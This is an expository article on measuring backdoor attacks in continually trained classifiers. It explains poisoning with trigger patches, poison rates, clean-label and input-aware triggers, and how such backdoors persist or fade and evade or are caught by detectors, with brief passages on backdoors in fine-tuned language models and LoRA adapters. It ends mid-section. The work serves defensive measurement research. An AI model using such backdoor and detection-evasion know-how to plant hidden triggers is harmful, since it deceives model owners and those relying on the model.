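# Measuring backdoor attacks on continually trained models when defenders look for them

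## Backdoors, sequential training and the defenders involved

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first demonstrated a backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). Their classifier of US street signs classified a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a certain sticker on it, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%.

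Many models in use keep learning from new data, but much of the research treats training as a one-time event. Each update can weaken an old backdoor, preserve it, or change the traces by which someone might find it. Measuring an attack on such a model therefore requires separate measurements of how well the backdoor works at a given time and how easily a given defender would find it.

### A backdoor in a two-class task

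For example, an attacker might target a model that learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs from 5,000 training photographs of each. The attacker puts a small white square in the corner of 500 dog photographs and changes their labels to "cat". The square is the trigger and "cat" is the target label. The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The model learns to tell cats from dogs using the 9,500 unaltered photographs, but it also learns from the altered ones that a white square means "cat". It still classifies ordinary photographs about as well as a clean baseline, which is the same model trained the same way on unpoisoned data.

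The example's 5% poison rate is typical of the literature. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also defines a poisoning ratio for each class. In the example, 500 of the 5,500 photographs now in the "cat" folder are altered, so anyone searching that folder faces a rate of about 9% rather than 5%.

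In a clean-label attack, the altered examples keep their correct labels, so a reviewer has fewer obvious mistakes to notice. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes input-aware attacks, in which a generator makes a separate trigger for each image and one image's trigger does not work on another. This undermines any defence that searches for a single reusable pattern.

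The buyer of a model can usually run only one check. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user tests the model on held-out examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target. Held-out photographs of cats and dogs don't contain the white square that triggers the backdoor, so a backdoored model can pass this test every time.

Poisoning that degrades a model on all its inputs is easier to notice than a backdoor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning and notes that routine performance metrics usually expose it. If the attacker had scrambled labels instead, the model would misclassify plain photographs and its owner would see accuracy fall. In NIST's scheme, targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs, such as one photograph of a dog, and needs no trigger.

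Adversarial examples are small changes to an input that make an honestly trained model err, without any change to the model itself. Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". Universal perturbations are more like backdoor triggers, because a single pattern fools a model on many different images. A backdoor still differs because it requires a change to the model as well as to the input, as Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) explain in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*. Measuring a backdoor therefore requires testing the trigger on the clean baseline too. If the white square makes an unpoisoned model classify some dogs as cats, those errors are not evidence of a backdoor.

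### Training on one task after another

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning roughly as training one model on a stream of data whose distribution changes, so that new knowledge adds to the old instead of replacing it. Researchers usually divide the stream into tasks. The example model might learn cats and dogs first, then cars and lorries, and so on through five tasks and ten classes. While it trains on the second task, few or none of the cat and dog photographs are available. A checkpoint is the saved state of the model after each task.

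The difficulty with sequential training is catastrophic forgetting. When a model trained on cats and dogs is then trained on cars and lorries, its parameters move towards values that suit the new task and away from those that suited the old one. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic losses, as van de Ven and colleagues recount. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

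One family of remedies, regularisation, penalises changes to what the model has learned. A well-known member, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. With one earlier task, that quantity becomes

$$\ell_{\text{total}}(\theta)=\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of parameter $i$ at the end of the earlier task, $F_i$ estimates how much that task depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages changes to important parameters. The other main family, replay, mixes examples of earlier tasks into later training, either from a stored buffer or from a second model that generates them. Replay constrains the parameters less. In a small network trained on five tasks, Guo, Kumar and Tourani measured an average parameter change of 3.93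 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, a method that keeps past examples in memory.

Later training can overwrite a backdoor planted during an early task, just as it can overwrite other things the model learned early. Guo, Kumar and Tourani planted three established backdoors in the first of five image tasks. All three failed after two or three more tasks, even though the model was trained with a regularisation method meant to reduce forgetting.

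Continual training could help other attacks. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a penalty on changing important parameters may protect the ones that carry a backdoor, and that replaying a buffer that contains triggered images reinforces the backdoor at every update. Some methods freeze a separate module for each finished task, which can also freeze the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) likewise contrasts forgetting, which may weaken a backdoor, with replay and regularisation, which may preserve it. These are arguments about mechanism, and measurements are needed to determine which effect is stronger in a given system.

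The result also depends on what the test asks of the model. In task-incremental learning the model knows which task an input belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes. In class-incremental learning it must choose among all the classes it has seen so far. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, trained networks on handwritten digits, two digits per task, and scored them both ways:

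| Training method | Accuracy, two digits of a known task | Accuracy, all ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.19% | 19.90% |
| EWC | 98.64% | 20.01% |
| Generative replay | 99.50% | 90.79% |
| All data so far, at every task | 99.66% | 97.94% |

A network that recognises only the last two of the ten digits scores 20%. EWC therefore looks nearly perfect in one column but useless in the other.

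The choice of which classes the test offers can also distort a measurement of a backdoor. Suppose the model has completely forgotten cats and dogs, including the trigger that made it label dogs as cats. If the test offers only "cat" and "dog", the model will guess "cat" for about half of the triggered dogs, and the attack will seem to work half the time. With all ten classes available, the model will probably assign most of those dogs to the newest classes, and the attack will seem to have stopped working.

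Attackers also differ in which training tasks they can poison. *BadGCL* (2026), on models of graph data, considers an attacker who can poison only the first task. It leaves two other continual-learning attacks out of its comparison because they assume an attacker who can also intervene during later tasks. When only the first task is poisoned, a high attack success rate after the fifth is evidence that the backdoor persisted, whereas with an attacker who can intervene later, it may reflect fresh poison. Attackers have also exploited continuous updating outside the laboratory. NIST cites Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which attackers fed crafted samples after release. NIST presents these as cases of poisoning in general, not of triggered backdoors, so they show little more than that attackers can poison models through updates.

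### Where a defender can act

A defender can act earliest by filtering the training data, with access to every example and its label. In *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned samples, the defender also controls training and holds a small set of trusted examples, but does not know whether the data contains poison, how much, of what type, or for which target label. In continual learning, the defender sees only the current task's data. The filter of Lin and colleagues works within that limit. It splits each class into two clusters by the model's internal features and, with exceptions for small or evenly divided classes, treats the tighter cluster as suspect, because images that share a trigger tend to resemble one another more than clean images do.

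Replayed examples need to be checked separately. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that the replay buffer persists between updates, so an attacker who corrupts it once influences all later training. The attack in that study flips labels and uses no trigger, so it is evidence that the buffer can be attacked, but not evidence about backdoors. A defender who inspects the buffer sees only a sample of each old task, but after the rest of the data is gone, that sample may be the last place where the original poison is visible.

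Someone inspecting a trained model for backdoors may see its parameters and internal activations, or only its outputs, and usually has neither the training data nor an input containing the trigger. Many detection methods try to infer the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, the first to do so, searches for a pattern for each class that would make the model assign inputs to that class.

A defender who screens inputs to a deployed model can see the real trigger even without the training data, but only once the attacker has used it. This defender sees one input at a time, with the model's response, and has to decide quickly. Guo, Tondi and Barni give the example of a self-driving car, where a slow decision is useless.

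Repair changes the model, for instance by pruning or retraining it, and a cautious owner may do it without having detected anything. Guo, Tondi and Barni require that accuracy on clean inputs stay about the same while the attack's success falls close to zero. An owner with no triggered inputs can check only the accuracy. Lin and colleagues warn that in continual learning, aggressive repair can also damage what the model knows from earlier tasks, and the data for relearning it may no longer exist.

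Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences act after training and 33% act during it, while few act before training or combine stages. Most of the evidence therefore concerns models that have finished training, and a continually trained model never quite finishes.

### What makes a defender strong

An attack that "evades detection" has evaded a particular defender, and defenders in the literature vary greatly in strength. Their strength depends on how much access they have, what they know about the attack, whether they can calibrate on clean models, and whether they can act after every task.

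The most familiar difference between defenders is what they can access. In *STEP* (2026), an outside auditor of audio models submits inputs, receives only a predicted label, and cannot alter the model. The defender in *ArcGen* (2025) receives a probability for each class and can train benign and backdoored models for comparison. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no data but can query the model's final classification layer directly. The last two defenders are hard to rank because each has something the other lacks.

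A defender may have partial knowledge of the attack. The defender in *DeBackdoor* (2025) knows a few generic kinds of trigger but no details of the one in use. Some assumption about the attack seems unavoidable. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without one, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If most of the cat photographs happened to show a litter tray, the model might learn "tray means cat" just as it learned the white square. Defenders with less access tend to need stronger assumptions. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) observes that defences needing only the model and a few labelled samples rely on assumptions about the trigger or the attack. The results of these defences hold for attacks that fit those assumptions.

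Calibration, which means choosing the score above which a detector raises an alarm, gets less attention and can matter as much. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 2 by default but recommends choosing one from labelled examples when available. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) sets its threshold with a pool of clean and poisoned reference models. The gain from calibration can be large. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small add-ons to language models, a hand-picked threshold of 0.10 caught only about 80% of the backdoored add-ons in one test, although no clean one had scored above 0.025. However, there were only four clean add-ons, so a threshold set at their highest score would have a one in five chance of raising a false alarm on a fifth from the same source.

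Clean models also have to resemble the model under test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that raised no false alarms until it was tested on clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of six then scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, and rescaling the weight changes before comparison removed both errors. Training on five tasks instead of one surely changes a clean model more than lowering the learning rate does. To calibrate a detector well, a defender would therefore need clean baselines trained on the same sequence of tasks, with a checkpoint after each task.

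The same problem affects the screening of inputs. *InstantForget* (2026) measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of clean data, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share $q$ of held-out clean inputs raises an alarm. With $n$ held-out inputs, the true false positive rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$q+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For $q$ = 5%, 1,000 held-out inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is 9.3%. It assumes that new clean inputs are like the held-out ones, which stops being true when photographs of lorries start to arrive. It also doesn't guarantee that the screen will catch any triggered input.

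A defender who can act after every task has more to examine than one who arrives later. The first can filter each task's data while it exists, compare successive checkpoints, and repair the model before the next update builds on the damage. A defender who arrives after the fifth task has only the final model and perhaps a buffer. The 500 altered dog images are gone by then, and even full access to the model's parameters does not recover them.

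### Why success does not settle detectability

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. It depends on the model and the trigger, while detectability also depends on the defender. Replacing an auditor who sees only labels with one who holds every checkpoint changes detectability but not the success rate.

An attack's success and its detectability sometimes rise together. NIST notes that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and describes a trade-off between an attack's success and the detectability of its samples. An attacker who alters 2,000 dog images instead of 500 will probably get a more reliable backdoor but also a more conspicuous "cat" folder. But the relation depends on where the defender looks. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet, an attack that warps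 images slightly, as stealthy in the image but not in the model's internal features, and an attack named Adap-blend as the reverse. Both attacks could have the same success rate, yet a defender who checked only the images or only the features would find just one of them. Only nine of the 183 papers in their survey report any result on an attack's stealthiness.

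## Attack success rate and clean accuracy across a sequence of tasks

Papers on backdoors usually report two numbers: the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA), which is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. For a model $f$, test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, a triggered copy $x_j^{+}$ of each input and a target label $k$,

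$$\text{CA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j)=y_j],\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq k}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j^{+})=k]}{\#\{j:\,y_j\neq k\}} .$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the cat-and-dog example, if a tester puts the white square on 1,000 new dog photographs and the model classifies 990 of them as cats, ASR is 99%.

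These formulas describe a single checkpoint. In continual learning, a tester can evaluate each checkpoint on every task trained so far. Let $a(t,i)$ be the clean accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, and $s(t,i)$ the ASR on that task at the same checkpoint.

### The task-by-time table

The table below uses invented numbers. An attacker poisons only the cat-and-dog task, and the model then learns cars and lorries, followed by ships and planes. In every test, the model chooses among all the classes it has seen so far. The number before each slash comes from the poisoned run, and the number after it comes from a clean baseline with the same task order and random seed. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

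| After training on | Accuracy, cats and dogs (%) | Accuracy, cars and lorries (%) | Accuracy, ships and planes (%) | ASR, triggered dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 96 / 97 | – | – | 99 / 2 |
| Task 2 | 88 / 90 | 95 / 95 | – | 80 / 4 |
| Task 3 | 79 / 83 | 90 / 91 | 94 / 95 | 45 / 6 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the bottom row. Forgetting compares the accuracy on each earlier task just after training on it with the accuracy at the end. For $N$ tasks,

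$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a(N,i),\qquad F=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big[a(i,i)-a(N,i)\big].$$

Here $A$ is 87.7% for the poisoned run and 89.7% for the clean one, and $F$ is 11 points against 9. Adding and subtracting $a(i,i)$ inside the first sum connects the two measures:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a(i,i)-\frac{N-1}{N}F .$$

Final accuracy is thus the average accuracy with which the model first learned its tasks, minus most of the forgetting. One experiment in *BadGCL* used a sequence of 35 two-class tasks and did not tell the model which task an input came from. Poisoning the first task with Sub-BD, an older attack designed for models trained once, reduced average final accuracy from 78.12% to 13.83% and raised forgetting from 5.04 to 68.42 points. By the formula, these figures imply an initial accuracy of about 80% for the poisoned run and 83% for the clean one, so the poisoned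 model learned its tasks almost as well and then forgot nearly all of them.

The attack-caused loss is the poisoned run minus the clean run:

$$\Delta a(t,i)=a_{\text{poisoned}}(t,i)-a_{\text{clean}}(t,i).$$

A negative value means that the attack reduced accuracy. In the example, it is −4 points on cats and dogs after the third task. A researcher without the clean baseline would see accuracy fall from 96% to 79% and might attribute the whole 17-point drop to the poison, although the clean model also lost 14 points. The same subtraction works for ASR. A researcher can also recompute the whole table after applying a removal defence.

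The poisoned and clean runs should share a seed and a task order because training results vary, sometimes by more than any plausible effect of an attack. In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues used a poison rate of 5% and trained once per setting. DER++, a replay method, scored 94.66% on CIFAR-10 when trained with poison and 93.75% without. A defence based on fine-tuning scored 74.44% on CIFAR-100 with poison and 39.19% without. Poison is unlikely to have improved a model by 35 points, so this difference is poor evidence about the attack. A shared seed removes only part of the variation because the two training sets differ, so researchers need several seeds and should average the differences between paired runs.

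Task order had a smaller effect in the case *BadGCL* examined. Its attack reached a final ASR of 95.48% on Reddit tasks in their original order. The average was 92.98% over ten random orders, in which the attacker poisoned whichever task came first.

### An average that hides a failing attack

In the invented example, ASR on triggered dogs is 99% after the first task, 80% after the second and 45% after the third. The mean of 75% overstates how well the attack works on the model now in use, which is the last checkpoint.

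The mean would also be 75% if ASR had climbed from 45% to 99%, and ASR did rise in *BadGCL* when a later update returned to the poisoned task. Reporting only the last value, 45%, hides the fact that the attack worked almost every time while the first checkpoint was in use. The full series, "99, 80, 45", takes up little more space than either summary. A paper that needs a single number can report survivability, the number of updates for which ASR stays above a threshold.

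*BadGCL* also requires that, after each later task, ASR be no more than a chosen amount below its value when the attacker left, and accuracy no more than another chosen amount below that of the unpoisoned run. If the tolerance for ASR were 20 points, the attack in the example would pass after the second task, when ASR has fallen 19 points, and fail after the third, when it has fallen 54. But the paper's main tables give only the values after the last task.

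Lin and colleagues average ASR over tasks instead of over time, testing every task after training on the last one. This suits their setting, in which the attacker poisons every task, but a mean of 75% could still combine 99% on the newest task with 45% on the oldest. The average is less suitable when the attacker has poisoned only one task of ten. If ASR is 90% on that task and 3% on each of the others, the mean is 11.7%, so the attack appears to fail even though it works on the poisoned task.

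### Which outcomes count as success

The definition of ASR leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, because a triggered cat that the model calls a cat is not evidence of a backdoor. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the test inputs belongs to the target class and the model still classifies those correctly. Including them changes the result from ASR to

$$\pi+(1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}.$$

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a model that ignores the trigger completely would score 50%.

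The inflation is worse when one class dominates the data. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) attacks models of tabular data, and its formula for ASR does not exclude the target class. In its data set of card transactions, 99.8% of the examples belong to one class. With that class as the target, ASR for one model was 99.86% at poison rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. A clean model that ignored the trigger would score about 99.8% on a test that included the target class. The test probably did include it, because the data set has only 492 transactions of the other class, and a single failure among them would put ASR at 99.80% or lower. With the rare class as the target, which avoids this problem, ASR ranged from about 86% to 99.99%, depending on the model and the poison rate.

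An ambiguous definition can also understate ASR. Lin and colleagues divide the number of triggered inputs "misclassified" as the target class by the total number of triggered inputs. If the total included inputs that truly belong to the target class, which cannot be misclassified as the target, ASR could never reach 100%.

An untargeted measure counts any wrong label as a success, which makes it a poor measure of a backdoor in continual learning, because forgetting also produces wrong labels. After the 35 tasks described above, Sub-BD had a targeted ASR of 3.12%. The model misclassified about 86% of ordinary inputs, however, so an untargeted measure would probably have given the failed attack a score above 80%. Some other attacks are intended to cause forgetting and the loss of accuracy that comes with it.

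### Testing the trigger on a clean model

A trigger can change the output of a model that has no backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, measured this effect by giving the same triggered inputs to each backdoored model and its clean counterpart. Their attack alters a trained model's parameters and then searches for an input pattern that pushes one class towards another, so some effect on the clean model was likely. Four of their sixteen results, from two kinds of image classifier, show how much it varied:

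| Classifier and change of class | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, one blood cell type to another (basophil to eosinophil) | 0% | 89% | 89 |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 60 |
| Vision Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 4 |
| Vision Transformer, fat tissue to image background | 96% | 100% | 4 |

The fat-tissue backdoor has the highest ASR of the four and the blood-cell backdoor the lowest. Subtracting the clean model's error rate on triggered inputs almost reverses that order. But a small difference does not prove that a backdoor is weak. When the clean model already errs on 96% of triggered inputs, a backdoor can add at most 4 points, so the test needs a different trigger or pair of classes.

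A continually trained model needs this control at every checkpoint because the clean model changes too. In the invented example, the clean model's ASR rises from 2% to 4% to 6% as forgetting makes it worse at recognizing dogs. Subtracting these rates leaves 97, 76 and 39 percentage points attributable to the backdoor.

### Two-class tasks and guessing

Many continual-learning experiments divide a data set into tasks of two classes each. Guo, Kumar and Tourani used SplitMNIST and SplitCIFAR10, which divide ten classes into five such tasks. If the model is given the task each input belongs to during testing, a model that has forgotten the task and guesses will have an ASR of about 50% even without a backdoor.

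With two labels, every error on a dog counts as a success for the attacker, so if the trigger has no effect, ASR equals the error rate on dogs. As accuracy on dogs falls from 97% to 60%, ASR rises from 3% to 40%, which could be misread as the backdoor growing stronger. This effect can push ASR above 50%, because a model that has forgotten the task may answer "cat" every time, which gives an ASR of 100%. The clean baseline at the same checkpoint gives the actual chance level for that system.

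A rough correction assumes that the backdoor controls a share $b$ of the triggered inputs, and that the model assigns the target label to a share $g$ of the rest for other reasons. Then

$$s=b+(1-b)g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

With $g$ at 50%, an ASR of 55% means that the backdoor controls only 10% of the inputs, and an ASR of 83% means that it controls 66%.

This correction matters for the results in *BadGCL*. When the model was given the task's identity, eight older attacks ended the 35-task sequence with ASR between 49.82% and 55.38%. All had begun at or near 100%, so they lost 45 to 50 points by the paper's measure of backdoor forgetting (the first ASR minus the last). If chance was 50%, the attacks had lost nearly all their effect. Another explanation is that the test included inputs from the target class, as the paper's definition seems to allow. A model that classified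 both classes perfectly and was unaffected by the trigger would then also score 50%. The tables leave the unpoisoned model's ASR blank, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right, but under either one little of the backdoor remained.

The same eight attacks ended at about 3% when the model had to choose among all 70 classes. Results of 50% and 3% are both compatible with a backdoor that has almost disappeared. The latent task backdoor of Guo, Kumar and Tourani, which Li and colleagues adapted to graph data for the *BadGCL* comparison, ended at 83.15% with the task known and 2.98% without it. This backdoor may have survived despite the low second figure. For example, the trigger could still make the model score "cat" above "dog" while a newer class, such as "lorry", scores higher than both. The attack would then fail in a system that considers every class but work in one that first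 narrows the choice to cats and dogs.

Clean accuracy should also be compared with chance. Guo, Kumar and Tourani tested six continual-learning methods without any attack. With a small network, one generative replay method averaged 22% on tasks with ten classes and 59% on tasks with two. Most of that difference comes from guessing, which gives 10% and 50% respectively. The method had covered only 13% and 18% of the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy, so an ASR from either model would be hard to interpret.

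Small differences from chance may also be sampling error. Each SplitCIFAR10 task has 2,000 test images, of which about 1,000 are outside the target class. A model that guesses at random between the two classes on 1,000 images will have an ASR between 47% and 53% in about 95% of tests.

### Percentage points, relative change and current practice

A "50% drop" in attack success rate can mean a fall of 50 percentage points or the loss of half the earlier value. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports "50% to 70% effectiveness drops" for established attacks on language models after several rounds of fine-tuning. The two meanings give the same result for an attack that starts at 100%, but for one that starts at 80%, a 50% drop leaves 30% under the first meaning and 40% under the second.

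Relative measures also don't show how well the attack worked initially. A ranking by relative persistence would put an attack whose ASR stays at 30% (100% retained) above one whose ASR falls from 99% to 90% (91% retained). Reporting both initial and final ASR avoids this problem. Cui and colleagues do so in one comparison, where an ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean data from the same sentiment task, while their own attack stayed at 100%.

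Recent papers differ in which inputs they test, when they test them and what they use a clean model for:

| Work | Inputs for ASR | When tested | Use of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Kumar and Tourani | The current task and later ones | During and after the attack | Accuracy of each learning method |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Triggered inputs in general | One finished model | Accuracy |
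| Lin and colleagues | All tasks, averaged | After the last task | Accuracy, from one seed |
| *BadGCL* | The poisoned first task | After every task; main tables give the last | Accuracy, averaged over five runs |
| Eggen and colleagues | One source class per attack | One finished model | Accuracy and ASR, over ten seeds |

Eggen and colleagues used the most informative control but did not study continual learning. Lin and colleagues and *BadGCL* train clean models on the same kinds of task sequence but report only their accuracy. Testing the trigger on those models would take little extra work, since they are already trained.

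### Does high clean accuracy mean stealth?

Unchanged clean accuracy shows only that an accuracy check would miss an attack. Many detectors instead examine the training data, the model's internal features or its parameters, any of which can differ between two models with identical accuracy. Papers nevertheless often treat unchanged clean accuracy as evidence that an attack is hard to detect. Tajalli and colleagues describe high clean accuracy as "ensuring its stealthiness". *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from the lack of harm to tasks that the attacker did not target.

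In *CatBack*, the poisoned models' clean accuracy stayed close to that of the unpoisoned models throughout. In the settings least favourable to the attacker, the attack evaded Spectral Signatures, a defence that looks for outliers among the training examples' internal features, in just over 78% of cases. The defence therefore had some success in the remaining fifth or so, which an accuracy check would have passed.

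An owner's ability to detect an attack by checking accuracy depends on what they can compare the result with. For a small network trained with EWC on SplitMNIST, Guo, Kumar and Tourani report an average accuracy of 100% without an attack and 91% with their latent task backdoor. An owner who knew the usual result on this benchmark would notice the loss, but one with new data might consider 91% quite good. Continual learning makes the comparison harder because owners expect accuracy on old tasks to fall. In the invented example, the owner sees a drop of 17 points on cats and dogs and has no clean baseline to show that a drop of 14 would have been normal.

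Authors also disagree, at least implicitly, about how much accuracy loss is acceptable. Eggen and colleagues call their reductions minimal, although one ResNet18 model's accuracy on tissue images fell from 93% to 84%. Stating the acceptable loss before the experiment would make such judgements easier to check.

An average can also hide damage that a more detailed accuracy check would find. In one *BadGCL* experiment with a regularisation method, the attack lowered average final accuracy only from 87.75% to 86.58%, but forgetting rose from 3.00 to 6.94 points. If an attack lowers accuracy on dogs by 20 points and doesn't affect nine other classes of equal size, the overall average falls by just 2 points. An owner who checks each class separately is much more likely to notice the drop.

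## How long a backdoor survives further training

A backdoor that works on 99% of triggered inputs today may fail after the model's next update. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2022) studies how quickly this happens.

They proposed a measure called γ-survivability: the largest number of updates, counted from the end of poisoning, during which ASR stays above a threshold γ. If $s_u$ is ASR after $u$ clean updates, then

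$$S_\gamma=\max\{u:\ s_1,\dots,s_u>\gamma\},$$

and $S_\gamma=0$ if the first clean update already brings ASR down to γ or lower. In the invented cat-and-dog example, ASR was 99% when poisoning stopped, then 80%, then 45%. With γ at 50%, survivability is 1. With γ at 40%, it is "at least 2", because the run ended before the attack failed.

Experiments often end while some backdoors still work. Li and colleagues followed each backdoor for 14 updates, so a score of 14 means "14 or more". An average that includes such scores understates how long the backdoors last.

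ASR can also cross the threshold more than once. In one of the language-model tests by Cui and colleagues, the BadEdit attack had an ASR of 69% at release, 48% after one round of fine-tuning and 51% after the next. With γ at 50%, its survivability is 0, even though the final model's ASR is above the threshold. The percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test prompts, so a three-point difference could easily be chance.

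### A theorem for strongly convex losses

For a simplified kind of model, Li and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on clean data eventually removes a backdoor. The attacker's training minimises

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\alpha L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the poison rate, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on ordinary data and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is low when triggered inputs receive the target label. Let $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ be the resulting parameters and $\theta^{*}$ the parameters that minimise $L_{\text{clean}}$ alone.

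The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex and smooth. A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some amount $\sigma$ in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point. Smoothness means that the curvature never exceeds some larger amount $M$. The theorem also assumes that the owner fine-tunes on data from the original distribution and uses a step size of $1/(\sigma_{\text{clean}}t)$ at step $t$.

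At $\theta^{*}$ the clean loss is flat, so only the poison pulls the parameters away, with a force of $\alpha\|\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta^{*})\|$. The curvature of the combined loss limits how far they can move:

$$\|\theta_{\text{mix}}-\theta^{*}\|\le\frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta^{*})\|}{\alpha\sigma_{\text{poison}}+(1-\alpha)\sigma_{\text{clean}}}.$$

According to the theorem, fine-tuning then brings the parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^{*}$ in

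$$N=\frac{\alpha M_{\text{poison}}}{\varepsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_{\text{poison}}+(1-\alpha)\sigma_{\text{clean}})}$$

steps. As an example, let $M_{\text{poison}}/(\varepsilon\sigma_{\text{clean}})$ equal 10,000:

| Poison rate | Steps if $\sigma_{\text{poison}}=\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ | Steps if $\sigma_{\text{poison}}=5\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 96 |
| 5% | 500 | 417 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 714 |
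| 50% | 5,000 | 1,667 |

The number of steps always rises with the poison rate, in direct proportion when the two curvatures are equal. But these are the steps needed to bring the parameters close to the clean ones, and the theorem does not establish how close they must be for ASR to fall below γ.

The proof also assumes that the poisoned model starts more than $M_{\text{clean}}^2/\sigma_{\text{clean}}^2$ away from $\theta^{*}$. That ratio is never less than 1, while the distance shrinks towards zero as the poison rate does. The assumption therefore fails for weak enough poisoning, and the bound no longer depends on the poison rate. The larger limitation is that the losses of deep neural networks are not strongly convex. Many parameter settings can fit the clean data equally well, and some of them may contain the backdoor.

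### Fifteen updates with gradual drift

Li and colleagues tested neural networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained an initial model on half of the training images and used the other half for 15 updates. For each update, they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees or shifted the photographs' hue a little further. Without the updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

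The experiments compared three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch to the image, Blend overlays a pattern on the whole image, and WaNet warps the image. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data by default, and did so only once, in either the initial training or the first update. Every setting used five separately trained models and a γ of 50%.

ASR declined over the updates for all three attacks on both data sets, while clean accuracy stayed level. Backdoors planted during the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted during an update. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer, and WaNet, whose trigger is the least visible, had the lowest survivability. Backdoors lasted less time when drift was faster.

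The effect of the poison rate contradicted the theorem. Survivability first rose with the poison rate, then fell, and at high rates it reached zero for every attack on both data sets. Li and colleagues left the cause to future work. A test at release can be misleading about persistence, because heavier poisoning generally raises the initial ASR but may produce a backdoor that the first clean update removes.

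The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had the strongest effect. As it rose from 0.005 to 0.5, survivability fell to zero in every case. The highest rate also damaged the model, reducing final accuracy from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on photographs. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and lowered it again within each update avoided most of this damage, with final accuracy of 99% on digits and 91% on photographs. In most cases, it also ended the attack in a single update. Lengthening each update from 5 passes through the data to 20 did much less to stop the attack.

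How long a backdoor survives depends on the model owner's training recipe as well as on the attack. A backdoor that lasted 14 updates at one low learning rate might not last through a single update with a different schedule.

### A 50% threshold on two-class tasks

A threshold of 50% is reasonable for the ten-class tests above, where a model that ignores the trigger would rarely choose the target label. On two-class tasks, guessing alone gives an ASR of about 50%.

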